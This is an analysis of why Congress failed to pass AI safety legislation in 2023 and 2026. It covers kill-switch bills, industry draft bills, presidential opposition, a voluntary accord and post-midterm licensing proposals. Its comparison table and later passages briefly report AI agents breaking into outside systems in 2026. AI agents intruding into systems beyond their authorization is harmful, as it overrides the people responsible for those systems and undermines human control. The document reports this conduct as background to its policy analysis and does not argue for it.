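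John Kennedy, who had asked witnesses in May 2023 about a "berserk wing" that might kill everyone, also wanted a kill switch, but his bill would let the companies control it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls the bill the AI Emergency Button Act. A company-controlled switch is of limited use if the company doesn't want to press it or doesn't know that it should. Kennedy chose a small measure on purpose. He told Everett and Gold, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

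Companies were now proposing legislation as well. OpenAI had asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory safety rules, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and the evaluators who tested models would need no license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Imminence is difficult to prove when a danger may be hard to see before release. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

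Advocates had also become better organized. On 16 September, twenty groups wrote to Thune and Schumer asking for mandatory independent evaluations and binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual. A shared list of demands was new, because in 2024 the groups angriest about the roadmap had not asked for anything on catastrophic risk. Some of that year's leading critics, such as EPIC and Friends of the Earth, did not sign.

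### Who stood in the way

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day. He thought fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated. Companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", he said, and should slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. None of the bills that Hawley, Kennedy or Obernolte was promoting would have imposed a moratorium, so this objection applied more to Sanders than to them.

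President Trump went further, writing in a social media post on 14 September that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and comparing it to his two impeachments. Solender quotes his argument about China from the same post, that President Xi Jinping had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. Trump said elsewhere that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, publicly disagreed that the risk was a hoax, but even he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first so that Congress could "codify some of them".

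On the evening of 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill, and Rand Paul objected. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He wanted to hear from the industry and have a debate first. Cruz had made nearly the same objection to Hawley in December 2023. Kennedy himself said, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say."

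Time was also short. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, saw no solution that would get a vote in the time left and pointed to other priorities. Senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation.

In 2026 Congress also disagreed over whether to override state AI laws, an issue that had hardly figured in 2023. The Senate draft would have overridden them, and the Frontier Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. An override was a natural concession to companies in exchange for federal duties, but it lost the bills support among Democrats and safety advocates. Cantwell, who was outside the Senate talks, opposed any override if the federal standard was too weak. The twenty groups wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. After the Senate's 99–1 vote of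 2025, negotiators could not expect the states' defenders to give way easily. Anthropic's draft met similar objections, and the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

### The president's voluntary substitute

The White House did act, but without binding rules on developers. In June, before the alarm, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order mainly about cybersecurity. In it, he asked companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

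On 29 September, about two weeks after the hoax post, Trump signed another order, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day, he and six companies announced an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

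Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December it set the accord's first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out.

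This is an odd record for a president who called the danger a hoax. It suggests that the incidents and warnings partly changed his mind, or at least that he thought he had to be seen responding. The result looks much like the promises Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, and it is just as hard to enforce.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, will probably chair it in place of Cruz. Trump will still have his veto, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

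The proposals got stronger after the election. In the first week of December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who tests | Main requirement | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before internal or external use | Celeste Maloy |
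| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent organizations | Approval before release | None |
| Revised Frontier Act (House) | Independent organizations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | None |

The MONITOR Act, sponsored by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a licensing regime of the kind Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act addresses danger inside the laboratory, which the 2023 outline ignored. It would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities. They could also require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

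None of the three would override stronger state laws. That may please the people who objected in September, but it also removes something Republicans wanted. Obernolte, who had sponsored the first Frontier Act with Trahan, had not formally joined the new one. The sponsors had stronger text but had lost some of the cross-party support a bill would need to pass.

Members were also trying to give the subject a permanent place in Congress. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The model is a good one because that committee could report bills to both chambers, while most joint committees only study issues. A similar committee would answer the complaint that nobody in Congress was responsible for catastrophic risk. It would also take jurisdiction from existing committee chairs, who would have to agree.

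The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus needs no such agreement. Moran founded it with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Newsweek describes it as the first caucus devoted to safety and security risks from advanced AI. A caucus can recruit members and draft text, but like Schumer's working group, it cannot report a bill to the floor. Whitesides complained that people in Washington too often presented the choice as doing nothing or banning AI altogether.

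By early December Congress had still not enacted a law requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks or reduce them. S. 2938 had not received a vote, the SAFE AI Act was only a discussion draft, and unfinished bills will lapse in January. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, wrote that he doubted Congress would ever act against the industry, because it funds politicians.

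### The two years side by side

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | None on a comparable scale | AI agents broke into outside systems, with no known deaths |
| Public concern | 61 percent saw risks to humanity, with little sign of an effect on votes | 91 percent wanted guardrails, and AI came up in the midterms |
| Company position | OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing | OpenAI asked for mandatory safety rules, and Anthropic drafted a bill |
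| Bill text | A one-page outline | Several bills, including one for licensing by December |
| Leadership support | Schumer held forums but brought no bill to the floor | Thune negotiated a bill, while Johnson refused to act before the recess |
| White House | Voluntary promises, then an order requiring test reports | "Hoax", then a voluntary accord |
| China argument | Used against a pause | Used against a moratorium and federal limits in general |

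The lack of an incident explains part of what happened in 2023. S. 2938 helps show how much, because its text stayed the same after Hawley introduced it in September 2025. A year later, he and Blumenthal could point to actual break-ins and get the bill a new hearing. Cruz and some of the companies also changed their positions, as one would expect if the earlier warning had lacked a visible event. But the bill still got no vote, so an incident of this size was not enough by itself.

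A defender of the explanation can answer that these were not real focusing events, since they left no grieving families or ruined coastline. That is a fair point, and Birkland's definition supports it. But any incident that isn't followed by a law can be called too small afterward, so anyone who makes this argument should say beforehand how large an incident would be enough.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were both present by September 2026, and politics was the missing stream. This weakens the idea that Congress mainly lacked a written proposal. Two of the largest companies were also asking for rules, which weakens the explanation that companies stopped the law by opposing it. However, they wanted rules they could accept, and the political fund that OpenAI's president helped to finance still gave members of Congress a reason to be careful.

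The obstacles inside Congress look more important than before. In each year, one senator's objection stopped a small bill, and each time he complained that it had not gone through a committee or a proper debate. An approaching election also used up the time. But procedure can't fully explain why no law followed, because Thune, who controlled the Senate floor in 2026, had helped write the main bill and could have made time for it. Republicans did not agree on the bill, and senators who say there is no time for a bill often mean that their party is divided over it.

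No law passed under Biden either, although he took the danger seriously, so legislation could fail without presidential opposition. That opposition probably mattered more in 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers and would have had to defy their own president. Securitization theory fits 2026 better than 2023. More senators accepted that AI could threaten survival, but the president and the Speaker openly rejected the claim, and they could stop a bill without persuading anyone else.

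The China argument came up in both years, so it cannot explain what changed between them, though it may help explain why neither produced a law. It was not always an argument against regulation. Amodei said he would accept a verifiable pause only if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Otherwise he wanted strong regulation in democracies, with chip controls and better laboratory security to slow China down enough to make that regulation feasible. He had recommended the same "breathing room" to senators in 2023. Congress still responded faster to rivalry with China than to the risk of losing control of AI. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's Jensen Huang at hearings over the possible diversion of its chips to China, which Huang said he had not known about, and within days they began talks on subpoenas.

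Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. At least five things in the table changed at once, and we can't know what would have happened in 2026 with the break-ins but without Coxon, or with a friendlier president. The models had also become far more capable, which could have caused the incidents, the alarm and the companies' change of mind. The two cases also aren't independent. Thune and Klobuchar were reworking their own bill from 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal had spent three years on theirs, so some of the improvements in the text of the 2026 bills came from time and practice rather than from any incident.

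The two periods also differ in length. After Altman's testimony in May 2023, the Congress then sitting had more than 19 months to pass a law. By early December 2026, only three months had gone by since the September warnings, and Congress had taken 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. If the next Congress passes a law in 2027, the lack of an incident will look like a much better explanation of 2023 than it does now, although the new Democratic majorities would explain the change equally well.
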